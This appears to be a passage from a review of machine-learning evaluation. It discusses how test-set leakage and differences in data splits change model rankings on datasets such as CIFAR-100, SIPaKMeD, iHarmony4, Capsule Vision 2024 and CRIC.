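Leakage distorts a comparison between models less if it raises all their scores by similar amounts. This seems to be common when the models are similar and use the same split. The order of six networks stayed the same on the cleaned CIFAR-100 test set. On SIPaKMeD, the rank correlation between the two splits was 0.82 for twelve networks, so about 6 of the 66 pairs changed order. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the networks' scores were close together.

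Rankings are less reliable when some models benefit more from leakage than others. The simple and the flexible peptide models kept their order, but most of the gap between them disappeared. On iHarmony4, Harmonizer's error within the recoloured object was higher than DucoNet's on the shared pictures and slightly lower on the rest. The two groups contain different kinds of pictures, which may explain the reversal. Buljić and Muminović also compared the rankings with results on a separate harmonisation dataset. Rankings from the full test list matched those results on all six pairs of models, and rankings from the cleaned list matched on five, so there is no sign that the cleaned list ranks models better.

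A change in ranking does not by itself show that leakage distorted the original order. Choi and colleagues rescored 24 entries to Capsule Vision 2024 using only the validation images from outside Kvasir-Capsule, and 19 entries changed places. But the new order matched the official test order less closely than the original had, with a rank correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.56. Leaving out Kvasir-Capsule had changed which findings and cameras counted most.

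Comparing scores across papers is riskier, because the papers may have used different splits. On CRIC, accuracy differed more between a random split and a split by slide than between the best and worst networks that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The worst network can therefore score higher on a random split than the best network does on a split by slide.
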